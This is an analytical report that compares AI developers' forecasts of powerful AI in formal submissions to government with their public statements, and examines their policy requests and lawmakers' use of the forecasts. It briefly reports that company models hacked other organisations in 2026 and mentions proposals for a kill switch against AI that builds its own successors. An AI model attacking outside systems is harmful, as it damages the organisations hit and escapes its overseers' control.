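Anthropic credited the announcement's forecast to its chief executive's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay doesn't contain it. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that there were "also ways it could take much longer". He then assumed, for the purposes of the essay, that it would come reasonably soon. The submission kept his early date but left out his warning about a long delay, and the announcement also left out "could".

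Anthropic wrote in the announcement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code, were further evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon. That might justify a firmer forecast in March than in October, but it doesn't justify attributing that forecast to the October essay.

The submission to the White House also described a less capable system than Amodei's essay did. The essay listed six properties, and the submission left out two of them: that the computers used to train the system could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that these copies could work separately or together. Without them, a single copy could count as the "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The smaller claim is more cautious in the sense that it is easier to fulfil, but an official who followed the submission's reference to the essay would have found a much bigger claim.

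The submission also stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic left that out of the announcement. The submission to the government was therefore bolder than the public announcement about January 2029, though more cautious about early 2027.

In December 2025, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra repeated the January 2029 claim to the Senate, again without a hedge. A month later, Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but "could also be considerably further out". Here the public text is more careful than the statement to the Senate.

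### Altman was firmer about AGI in the Senate

Altman's statements are the closest match, because he made both himself and gave the same deadline. In January 2025, TIME quoted him telling Bloomberg that AGI "will probably get developed" during Trump's term. In May, he wrote to the Senate that OpenAI was "now confident that we'll reach that milestone" in the same period. The Senate wording is stronger, since someone who puts the chance at 60 percent can say "probably" but would be stretching the word to say "confident". He had similar complaints about the term "AGI" both times, calling it "very sloppy" in the interview and "weakly defined" in his testimony.

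Altman may simply have become more confident in the intervening four months, which is a long time in AI. But his wording suggests he may have reused a phrase from a different claim. In *Reflections*, a blog post from the same January, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", without giving a date. The testimony attaches "now confident" to a deadline, but a company can know how to build something without knowing when it will be finished.

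Altman seems at first to have been more careful in his testimony to the Senate than in public. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay he published in June, a month after he testified, he declared that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He said nothing so dramatic in his Senate statement, where he described AGI as a tool, though "the most powerful tool ever".

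The essay's dated forecasts are also worded slightly more firmly than those he gave senators. He had told them that AI "may" unlock scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and that robots "could" raise productivity in 2027. In the essay, systems that can work out novel insights "will likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

But each capability is smaller than those Altman described to the Senate. One novel insight is much less than "a new wave of scientific breakthroughs", and a robot that can do some task might not affect the productivity of a whole economy. Smaller achievements are more likely, so Altman could have written both passages without changing his beliefs. The difference in verbs therefore doesn't show that he was more careful in the Senate.

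The result also depends on which informal text one picks. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks after *Reflections*, amid rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told excited fans to lower their expectations. His testimony to senators would seem exaggerated to a critic who compared it with that message, but understated to one who compared it with *The Gentle Singularity*.

In June, Altman also wrote about using AI tools to build better AI, which he hadn't raised in his statement to the Senate in May. He called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and pointed out that progress would be very different if researchers could do ten years' work in one year, or in a month. Senators deciding how urgently to act would have had good reason to want this information.

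### OpenAI put its research target on a livestream

OpenAI's announcement of its March 2025 submission was more cautious than the submission itself, while the opposite was true of Anthropic's announcement that month. In the submission, Lehane wrote to the White House about people's freedom "to access and benefit from AGI". On its website, OpenAI (2025) printed nearly the same passage but changed "AGI" to "AI as it advances". It also left out Lehane's claim that America's AI sector "approaches" AGI. OpenAI copied much of the rest word for word, so the changes were probably deliberate, though the announcement could have come from an earlier draft.

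On 27 October 2025, Lehane wrote to the White House science office again, but gave no date for AGI and did not mention AI that does AI research. The next day, someone asked on an OpenAI livestream when AGI would happen. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He also set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. He warned that OpenAI might fail completely, but thought the public should know what it was attempting.

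A company can sensibly set a goal it has a 30 percent chance of achieving, and Altman gave no odds, so his target isn't a forecast. But he named a month and admitted the company might fail, which is more useful than the word "approaches". If the target was important enough to publish in the public interest, the government's science office was an obvious place to send it, even in a letter mainly about electricity and regulation.

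OpenAI made a similar omission the following year. Lehane's letter to congressional leaders on 26 May 2026 didn't mention automated research. Thirteen days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI doing AI research would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years.

OpenAI's public wording about March 2028 has also varied considerably. Altman and Pachocki wrote of an "internal belief" that by then "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside people. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) returned to "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" and reported "strong progress". It described a system that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) explained the same target as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. These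 differences left OpenAI's considered view in 2026 unclear.

OpenAI was bolder with the White House than with the public about scientific discovery in 2026. In a public statement in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI in 2026 to be capable of "very small discoveries". It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028, but added that it could be wrong. In December, OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada told the White House science office in *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025) that 2026 would be "the Year of AI and Science", when AI "begins unlocking breakthroughs in scientific discovery".

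A forecast of very small discoveries is quite different from a forecast of breakthroughs. Park did list some more modest abilities, such as helping to design experiments and cutting research cycles from days or weeks to hours. Park also said that America could fully realise the promise only if its researchers had reliable access to advanced computing. But Park's covering letter gave no indication that OpenAI had publicly placed the more significant discoveries in 2028 or later.

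### Clark is hard to compare

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark gave the House several dates for the arrival of powerful AI. That morning, Semafor published *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), based on an interview with him about the hearing. The article quotes him on Chinese nuclear plants and on where to build data centres, but includes no such dates. Short news stories leave out most of an interview, so the omission is almost no evidence that he was more guarded with journalists.

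Clark's shift during the hearing is more informative. He dropped his hedges, which suggests that speaking without a script makes a forecast firmer, even in a formal setting.

### Scoring the pairs

The table compares each pair on the six parts of a timeline claim. "Formal" or "Public" marks the text that claims less or expresses more doubt on that part. "None" means neither text includes the part. The last column names the person or body behind each text, formal first.

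| Claim | Capability | Date | Verb | Stated confidence | Conditions | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI "could emerge", and Anthropic's announcement (March 2025) | Same | Formal | Formal | Same | None | Company; company |
| Powerful AI (December 2025 and January 2026) | Same | Public | Public | Public | None | Chhabra; Amodei |
| AGI in Trump's term (January and May 2025) | Same | Same | Same | Public | None | Altman; Altman |
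| Altman's examples for 2026 and 2027 (May and June 2025) | Public | Same | Formal | Same | None | Altman; Altman |
| AGI, and OpenAI's announcement (March 2025) | Public | None | Public | None | None | Lehane; unsigned |
| Scientific discovery in 2026 (November and December 2025) | Public | Same | Same | Same | Formal | Park; unsigned |
| Automated AI research (October 2025) | No formal claim | – | – | – | – | Lehane; Altman |
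| Powerful AI (June 2025) | No public claim | – | – | – | – | Clark; Clark |

The public text is more careful in eight cells and the formal text in four. I wouldn't read much into the totals, since the cells aren't equally important and some scores are debatable. But if formal settings reliably made developers more cautious, the formal text should be more careful in most cells.

### What readers hear in "could" and "expect"

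Scoring the verbs is reliable only if readers agree on what they mean, and readers can disagree widely. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

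Andrew and Michael Mauboussin found a similar spread when they surveyed about 1,700 people for the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. Respondents took "real possibility" to mean anything from about 20 to 80 percent. If officials disagree as much about what Anthropic's "could emerge" means, one might set the forecast aside while another starts planning for it.

Words like "could" may also mislead readers. In 2013 the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková published experiments on how people use "can" in predictions. Speakers tended to use it for the most extreme outcome in a range, such as the longest time a battery had ever lasted. People who judged such statements thought the outcomes considerably more probable than they were. If "could" works the same way, a developer might use it for the earliest date it can imagine. The word would protect the developer if that date proved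 wrong, but a legislator might take the date as a reasonable guess.

Publishing definitions of terms doesn't ensure that readers will interpret them as defined. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers understood the language of the UN's climate panel. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent, but readers typically gave it a much lower number, even with the definitions available.

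American intelligence agencies now use a standard scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. The scale doesn't include "could" or "expect." Under the same rules, analysts may not put a level of confidence and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers confuse them. Altman's "confident that we'll reach that milestone" can cause the same confusion, since he might have meant that AGI was very probable or that he had good grounds for his estimate.

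Journalists have disagreed about what developers are forecasting. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) took Altman's post *Reflections* to mean that AGI would arrive in 2025. The article seems to have combined his sentence about knowing how to build AGI with the next one, which said that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. VentureBeat (2025) noted that the same post gave no timeline for AGI.

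Some news coverage also overstated OpenAI's March 2028 target. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, presented a goal as a promise. When Altman and Pachocki reworded the target in a June 2026 post, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was "backing away" from fully autonomous research. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a story from the AFP news agency, reported that OpenAI was "predicting" in the same post that AI able to design its successors with little human involvement would arrive by March 2028. The Decoder was closer to the text, which uses the word "may", refers to a "fraction" of the research, and has people still doing part of the work.

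### Why the wording differs

Legal review, the obvious explanation for any caution in formal documents, fits these pairs poorly. The two firmest claims, "will be built during this Administration" and "confident", both appear in formal documents, though lawyers would presumably have challenged them first. Lawyers also have little legal reason to object to an honest forecast.

Lawyers may now have more influence over the public texts. The Star reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. American securities law restricts what a company can say in public while it prepares such a sale. On 8 June, OpenAI published a sentence with the words "Our internal belief is that", followed by "may", which sounds like wording a lawyer has reviewed. This is a guess based on style and timing, and Altman and Pachocki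 might equally have changed their minds about what was achievable or desirable.

Developers also fit their claims to the audience. Anthropic gave the end of Trump's term as a deadline in its submission and in Chhabra's testimony, but not in the web announcement. Park's claim that 2026 would be the year of AI and science went to an office that wanted ideas for speeding up science. The audience explains Park's boldness better than formality does. It doesn't fully explain the presidential deadline, though, because Altman had used it in a magazine interview before he used it in the Senate.

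Companies also write their public statements with an audience in mind, including investors. In June 2026, The Star quoted Gary Marcus dismissing both companies' talk of a possible slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing". Amodei had raised a related worry in *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that AI companies describing the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists". A blog post is therefore a poor guide to what a company's leaders privately believe. If a formal forecast is weaker than a blog post, either the company was cautious with the government or it exaggerated on the blog.

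Much of what looks like caution in the formal texts is vagueness. Anthropic protected itself by writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026, but this gave officials no information about the chance of a long delay. Amodei also protected himself when he wrote that powerful AI could be "considerably further out", but only his wording helps someone plan, because it showed that he took a long delay seriously. Anthropic's date scores as "Formal" in the table because an earliest date claims less than a window, but the window is more useful because readers can check it in the spring of 2027.

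Different authors may account for several of the remaining differences. Policy staff signed OpenAI's letters to the White House, while its chief executive and chief scientist wrote about research targets in public. Lehane and Park may have avoided the March 2028 target because explaining it wasn't their job. In the two scored pairs where Altman vouched for both texts, he was firmer about AGI in the Senate, and on his later examples he used weaker verbs for larger claims. Those pairs don't show a general rule, and the author may differ even within them, because OpenAI's staff probably helped write the testimony.

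### A study that could settle it

Six scorable pairs are far too few to show whether developers are more careful in formal documents. If each pair were a coin toss, a split of at least five to one, in either direction, would occur about 22 percent of the time. The pairs also come from only two companies and weren't chosen at random. People remember and quote bold statements, so any search for informal forecasts will find too many bold ones.

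A proper study would collect every formal document from the leading developers over several years. Researchers could begin with NITRD's archive of responses on the AI Action Plan, but it holds at most one from each developer, so they would need to add testimony, written answers, letters, and submissions to state and foreign governments. For each document, they would gather everything that the same company's leaders published or said in interviews within 30 days before or after it. They should set the rules for matching texts before reading them.

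The researchers would then extract every timeline claim, remove the speaker's name and the setting, and show the claims in random order to readers who didn't know which were formal. Congressional staff would be ideal for this. Each reader would estimate how likely the speaker thought the capability was to arrive by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028. These estimates would measure what the wording conveys, which a count of hedges can't do. A separate group would score the six parts, so that the researchers could distinguish vague claims from claims that express doubt.

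If formal wording really were more careful in 60 percent of pairs, researchers would need about 200 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. They should compare texts by the same author where possible. They should also record each forecast that a company made in public but left out of a formal document from the same weeks, or they would miss omissions like the March 2028 target.

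Even with 200 pairs, researchers would need the drafts to learn why the wording differed. The drafts would show, for example, whether a company's scientists wrote "will" and its lawyers changed it to "could". The writers' own probabilities, recorded privately before anyone edited the text, would help even more.

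## What did the companies ask for on the strength of these forecasts?

Anthropic asked the government for tighter controls on chip exports, federal testing of AI models and 50 gigawatts of new electric power. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, copyright rules that allow training, public support for infrastructure and fewer limits on selling chips to friendly countries. Most of these requests would still make sense if powerful AI came five years later than forecast. The clearest exception is Anthropic's argument about one chip made for the Chinese market, which depends on how much computing power China has in 2026 and 2027.

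A forecast can make a policy seem important because AI will be very capable, and urgent because that will happen soon. Moving the forecasts back five years would weaken only the urgency. Anthropic's earliest date would become late 2031 or 2032, and the deadline both companies gave would become January 2034.

### Chips for China

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training, but it is very good at generating text, which developers now do in bulk when they train models by trial and error. Anthropic didn't include a date in this argument.

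That September, after the government had decided to license the sales, Clark argued that large-scale exports would speed up Chinese AI in 2026 and 2027, when it mattered most. He concluded that "the strategic window for export controls is now". He cited an estimate that the H20 runs finished models about 20 percent faster than the H100, which the US already barred from China. Chinese firms including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025.

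This argument depends on the early date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40 percent a year. That is more than a fivefold gain over five years, so H20s bought in 2025 would be a poor choice for a Chinese data centre in 2031. With a later date, Anthropic could still object to selling China each new generation of chips, but it couldn't say that this sale would decide the race.

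A delay would also give China longer to learn to make its own chips. In his December testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) pointed out that China might stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a full set of chip-making machines would let it keep producing them over the long term. He added that such machines are exceptionally hard for a country to develop for itself, and he wanted tighter controls on both the chips and the machines. If powerful AI is ten years away, the machines matter more relative to any one shipment of chips.

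### Testing and state laws

Anthropic wanted the White House to keep the federal AI Safety Institute, develop tests for national security risks and give the testers classified computing facilities. It wrote that "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks, but that the government first had to be able to gather that evidence. These requests would still be well justified if powerful AI arrived later than forecast, because Anthropic was already reporting worrying progress in biology and good tests take time to design.

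Anthropic's gradual approach better fits a later date for powerful AI than the one it forecast. In June 2025, Clark told Representative Ro Khanna that it was too early to decide whether tests should be mandatory, and that the tests should ideally be ready within a year. By his own forecast, Congress would then have had perhaps six to nine months to make them mandatory before powerful AI arrived. Someone sure of that forecast might have asked for a law immediately.

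Clark also cited the short timeline in the dispute over state laws. He told Representative Darin LaHood that there "must be a Federal solution", built around transparency and the safety and security of AI companies. He feared that without one, an accident would provoke extreme overregulation. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), he then told Representative Seth Moulton that if Congress didn't produce a federal framework, "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level".

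That position would still make sense if powerful AI arrived later than forecast. The House version of the proposed ban, as quoted in TheZvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. A ban passed in mid-2025 would have lasted until mid-2035, so it would still have been in force when powerful AI arrived even if Clark's forecast was five years too early.

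### Where the 5 and 50 gigawatts came from

Anthropic projected in March 2025 that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of additional power for the AI industry by the same year. It didn't show how it had reached either figure.

Anthropic's July 2025 report, *Build AI in America*, gave the reasoning but changed the dates. It estimated that a single training run would need two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028, provided the US expanded its energy supply. A "handful" of American companies would each need five gigawatts. Anthropic put their total at 20 to 25 gigawatts, which implies four or five companies. Running finished models for customers would take at least as much again, bringing the total to 40 to 50 gigawatts or more by 2028.

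Anthropic checked the total against outside forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted 56 gigawatts of American demand in 2028, excluding cooling. RAND had projected 117 gigawatts worldwide, and the US accounts for almost half of the world's data-centre power use. These forecasts support the 50 gigawatts for 2028, but not for 2027, the year Clark had given the House a few weeks earlier. Anthropic has since become vaguer about the date. When it announced that it would cover rises in household electricity prices caused by its data centres, it wrote that the industry would need at least 50 gigawatts "over the next several years".

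The five gigawatts look much too early by Epoch AI's estimates. In a study with EPRI, the power industry's research institute, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would draw only 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028, as S&P Global reported, and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Training runs in 2025 drew about 100 to 150 megawatts, so reaching five gigawatts in two years would have required six- or sevenfold growth a year. Epoch AI expected 2.2- to 2.9-fold. It also considered it plausible that all American AI together would use more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, so Anthropic's total seems to be off by only two or three years.

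The power request doesn't depend on the forecast of powerful AI, and its timing doesn't fit the forecast well. Anthropic wrote in July that a very large data centre could take up to two years to build, and that one meant to open by 2028 needed its permits by 2026. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or early 2027, developers would have had to build it with power that was already available or on the way. The new plants would have been useful for running many copies of it and training its successors, which is a good reason to build them, but they would have come too late to help America develop it first.

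If AI arrived five years late, the plants would be ready in time. A delay caused by a shortage of electricity would strengthen the case for building them, but if AI was late because larger models had stopped getting much better, companies might no longer want the power.

### OpenAI's case for speed

In March 2025, Lehane gave the White House two reasons to hurry: AGI was near, and China meant to take the lead by 2030. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, testifying to Congress, quoted China's stated goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by then. China may not achieve this goal, and its wording doesn't mention AGI. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the 2030 goal at the hearing where Altman testified that May, according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. If AGI were delayed until 2034, China would still be aiming for 2030,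 so much of OpenAI's argument would be unaffected.

Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. He proposed protecting companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they volunteered to work with the Commerce Department on testing and security. He argued that such state rules burden American companies and are hard to enforce against Chinese ones. That argument would apply equally whether powerful AI arrived in 2029 or 2034. But a later date would weaken the case for removing state rules first, because Congress would have more time to write federal ones.

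Lehane made the most dramatic argument, saying that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on anything while American ones lose the protection of fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He didn't estimate how much worse a model would be without the disputed material. If powerful AI arrived five years later than forecast, companies would have time to negotiate licences, which would be expensive but probably wouldn't end the race.

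For infrastructure, Lehane asked for tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power, along with a national programme to build transmission lines. He noted that a line can take ten years or more to complete. A line started in 2025 and built in ten years would open six years after 2029, Altman's deadline for AGI. The programme was meant to speed up construction, but it still seems more likely to help in the 2030s than by 2029.

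By October, Lehane wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. According to OpenAI, the US had added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China had added 429. Unlike Anthropic's 50 gigawatts, this target was for the whole country's needs, including replacing old power stations.

### Similar dates, different rules

The companies disagreed most directly about a January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three tiers for AI chip exports. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic wanted to lower that threshold because it feared smuggling. OpenAI wanted to move most middle-tier countries into the top tier and abolish the caps on how much computing power a country could buy.

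| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Tighten controls, including on the H20 | Keep strict controls and perhaps extend them |
| Chips for middle-tier countries | Review smaller orders | Promote most countries and end the caps |
| State AI laws | Pass a federal framework, or else leave states free to act | Shield companies that join a voluntary federal programme |
| Testing | Build government tests, then require them if the evidence warrants it | Voluntary |
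| Copyright | No request in March 2025 | Protect training as fair use |
| Power | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | 100 gigawatts a year for the whole country |

Both companies expected something like human-level AI or better by January 2029, so the forecast can't explain these differences. A short timeline leaves less time to correct mistakes, which favours caution, and less time to stay ahead of China, which favours speed. People weigh these differently depending on whether they worry more about mistakes or about China taking the lead.

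Altman has both asked for regulation and opposed it. In 2023, when he wasn't sure how far off AGI was, he asked senators to create a licensing agency. In 2025, when OpenAI said it was confident of reaching AGI within four years, he opposed a much lighter set of rules. TheZvi's post includes two differing summaries of what Altman called "disastrous": a requirement that developers vet their systems before release, and a requirement for government approval. Asked whether the federal standards agency should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted the change in his stance.

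Altman explained that he had become more afraid that regulation "could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. That may be sincere, but it is odd that he asked for less oversight as the date he forecast for powerful AI got closer.

### Do the forecasts serve the business?

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage, and Sacks claimed that Anthropic wanted rules that would sideline its competitors. The Star reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. Such rules could plausibly have that effect, because a large company can afford compliance staff more easily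 than a start-up can.

As evidence, Sacks said Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups. Clark's answer to Moulton shows that Anthropic wanted states to keep their powers, but only as a fallback, and it doesn't show that the company disbelieved its own forecast. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing". Gizmodo reported that he also said working with start-ups had taught Anthropic that a federal standard was important. The investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

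OpenAI's requests involved more money. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in November 2025 cited both OpenAI's appeals for tax credits and loans and a remark by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, that the government could "backstop" its data-centre investments. Friar later said the word had "muddied the point". But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that Lehane had also asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip-making to AI data centres. OpenAI was planning sites that would bring in over $400 billion of investment in three years. If only a quarter of that qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion to OpenAI and its partners.

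Anthropic also stood to gain from what it asked for. Chip controls hold back DeepSeek, a competitor of Anthropic's. Clark wanted agencies to buy directly from AI companies and to give practically every federal worker an AI assistant, and Anthropic sells a version of Claude to the government.

The best reply is that some requests would cost the companies money. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of "our near-term profit interest", though he didn't say how much revenue the company gave up. He then suggested that Congress consider similar restrictions for the whole sector. These would keep those customers from moving to Anthropic's rivals, so either patriotism or commercial self-interest could explain the request.

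Anthropic's openness to mandatory testing is also weaker evidence than it looks. When Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether safety would slow America down, Clark compared it to seat belts and airbags, which he said had expanded the car market. If he is right, a company known for safety would profit from strict standards.

The companies' suggestions about taxes are harder to explain as self-interest, because AI companies could end up paying more. Anthropic asked the White House to study how AI might change the national tax base, and Representative Jill Tokuda reminded Clark that Amodei had publicly suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue. Clark didn't address the idea in his answer. OpenAI's Lehane also proposed something that would cost AI companies money, which was to require them to provide "meaningful amounts of compute" to public universities. Neither company said how much it was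 willing to pay.

These documents don't establish the companies' motives. People who sincerely expect powerful AI by 2027 have good reason to start an AI company and lobby for chips and electricity, so belief and self-interest lead to most of the same requests. Anthropic pushed its power estimates back by a year in July 2025 but in September 2025 still expected very powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, which is weak evidence that it didn't simply tailor its forecast to its lobbying. Altman's reversal on licensing suggests that something other than his timeline drove his requests, but the timeline could still have been sincere. The dates each company used in its own hiring plans and power contracts would be better evidence, because a company loses money if it bases those on a forecast that is too early.

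## How have officials used the forecasts?

Officials have repeated developers' forecasts, rounded them and used them in arguments, but none seems to have publicly given a developer's date as the reason for a decision. Members of Congress mostly cited the forecasts to support positions they already held. The White House included several of the companies' requests in its AI Action Plan but none of their dates, and two of its officials dismissed the idea that AGI was close. Legislators pressed OpenAI and Anthropic hardest in the summer of 2026, after the companies' models hacked other organisations.

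### Repeating and rounding

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might supply every missing step in a biological attack within two to three years. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at two years" and that "it may be shorter" (The Washington Times, 2023).

Amodei's forecast period ended in July 2026, while Blumenthal's ended by July 2025. Amodei had said in his written testimony that the danger would come if developers didn't put suitable guardrails in place, but Blumenthal left out that condition. Blumenthal thought the wait might be shorter because development had sped up, though the growth in computing power had not. He wanted Congress to create an agency to regulate AI, and a nearer danger made that seem more pressing, but Congress didn't create one.

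Other legislators have cited forecasts without their dates. In June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked Jack Clark about the possible loss of "10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs" and credited the figure to her colleague Shontel Brown. The transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party shows no such figure in Brown's questions. The likely source is Amodei, who had publicly warned a month earlier that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Tokuda seems to have combined his two figures and left out the time frame.

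A year later, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, that AI chief executives had predicted "levels of unemployment we have not seen since the great depression". The 19 signers kept the word "could" but named no executive, and they gave no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong. If they had Amodei's prediction in mind, only the upper half of his range fits their description, because American unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020.

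### Arguing for votes and bills

Representative Seth Moulton made the most direct attempt to use a forecast to influence votes. At the June 2025 hearing, Clark told him that there was very little time to act and that states should keep the option of regulating AI if Congress didn't. Moulton replied that he hoped this would "inform our colleagues' votes" on a large budget package due at the end of the week, which included the proposed ban on state AI laws.

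On 1 July, six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Moulton got the result he wanted, but there is little reason to credit Clark's forecast for it. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue from that week, described an opposition that was already well organised. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had attacked the ban in a newspaper article, and on the day Clark testified, a group of Republican senators reportedly asked their leader to remove it. Transformer quoted none of them on when powerful AI would arrive. Moulton had also given other reasons before Clark said anything to him about timing, arguing that Congress was 20 years late in regulating social media and that it could learn from what states tried.

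At the same hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres attacked another part of the bill, which would have ended most tax credits for clean energy. He wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and asked Clark whether it was wise to restrict the energy supply during a race. Clark answered with Anthropic's estimate that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027, but he declined to discuss specific power sources. Torres cited an analysis that the cuts would endanger over 156 gigawatts of planned capacity, about three times what Clark said the industry would need.

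Congress passed the bill in early July and cut the credits back sharply. Moulton and Torres had both used Clark's forecasts to try to influence the bill, but only Moulton got what he wanted. Republicans, who controlled both chambers, were split over the AI ban but mostly agreed on cutting the credits, which explains both outcomes better than anything Clark said.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced in his opening statement at the hearing, before Clark had spoken, that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The bill would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He illustrated the danger with a clip from *The Matrix* and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. He mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark, so he may have heard Anthropic's dates in private, but he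 gave no date for AGI when he argued for the bill.

Like the forecasts, his proposal would have had the problem that a regulator would need some test of when a system had become AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. Congress hadn't passed the bill by August 2026, when Casar and colleagues complained that it had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI.

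At that hearing, Representative Nathaniel Moran endorsed a red line against AI that can build its own successors. Mark Beall, who is not a developer, had proposed the line, and neither man attached a date to it. Moran later introduced a bill with Representative Ted Lieu that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a person could shut them down. Lieu was still promoting the bill in September 2026, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). A kill switch might help after a company had built AI that could create its own successors, but it wouldn't stop a company from building it.

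Transformer wrote that legislators at the hearing had shown an awareness of AGI that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Its examples suggest that this awareness came more from Beall's account of what might go wrong than from Clark's forecast. Beall had described collapsing power grids and incurable viruses, while Clark had described a country of geniuses in a datacenter and given a date. Representative Dusty Johnson told Beall that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and Tokuda cited Beall when she asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems.

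### What the White House took from the companies

The White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025, four and a half months after Anthropic had told it that powerful AI would exist before January 2029. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, gives no date by which AI will have any particular capability, and uses the word "powerful" only in its ordinary sense.

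The closest thing to a forecast of capability in the White House's AI Action Plan is a warning on page 22, in a section on testing, that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had expected dramatic advances in biology and cyberattacks over two to four years. The plan covers much the same subject but gives no timeframe. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary from an institute that studies AI law, praised the section for recognising the possibility. Agencies that have to hire and equip testers would want a more specific timeframe, since "near future" could mean next year or the next five years.

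The White House also made its own forecast, that AI would improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". This is as firm as Anthropic's "will be built", and the plan offers no evidence for it. It is also hard to reconcile with later pages of the plan, which propose money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI and a research hub to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

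The table compares the companies' main requests with the plan.

| Request | Company | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tests for national security risks | Anthropic | Tests in partnership with developers, with no requirement to take part |
| Classified computing for testers | Anthropic | Wider use of classified computing, and new security standards for data centres |
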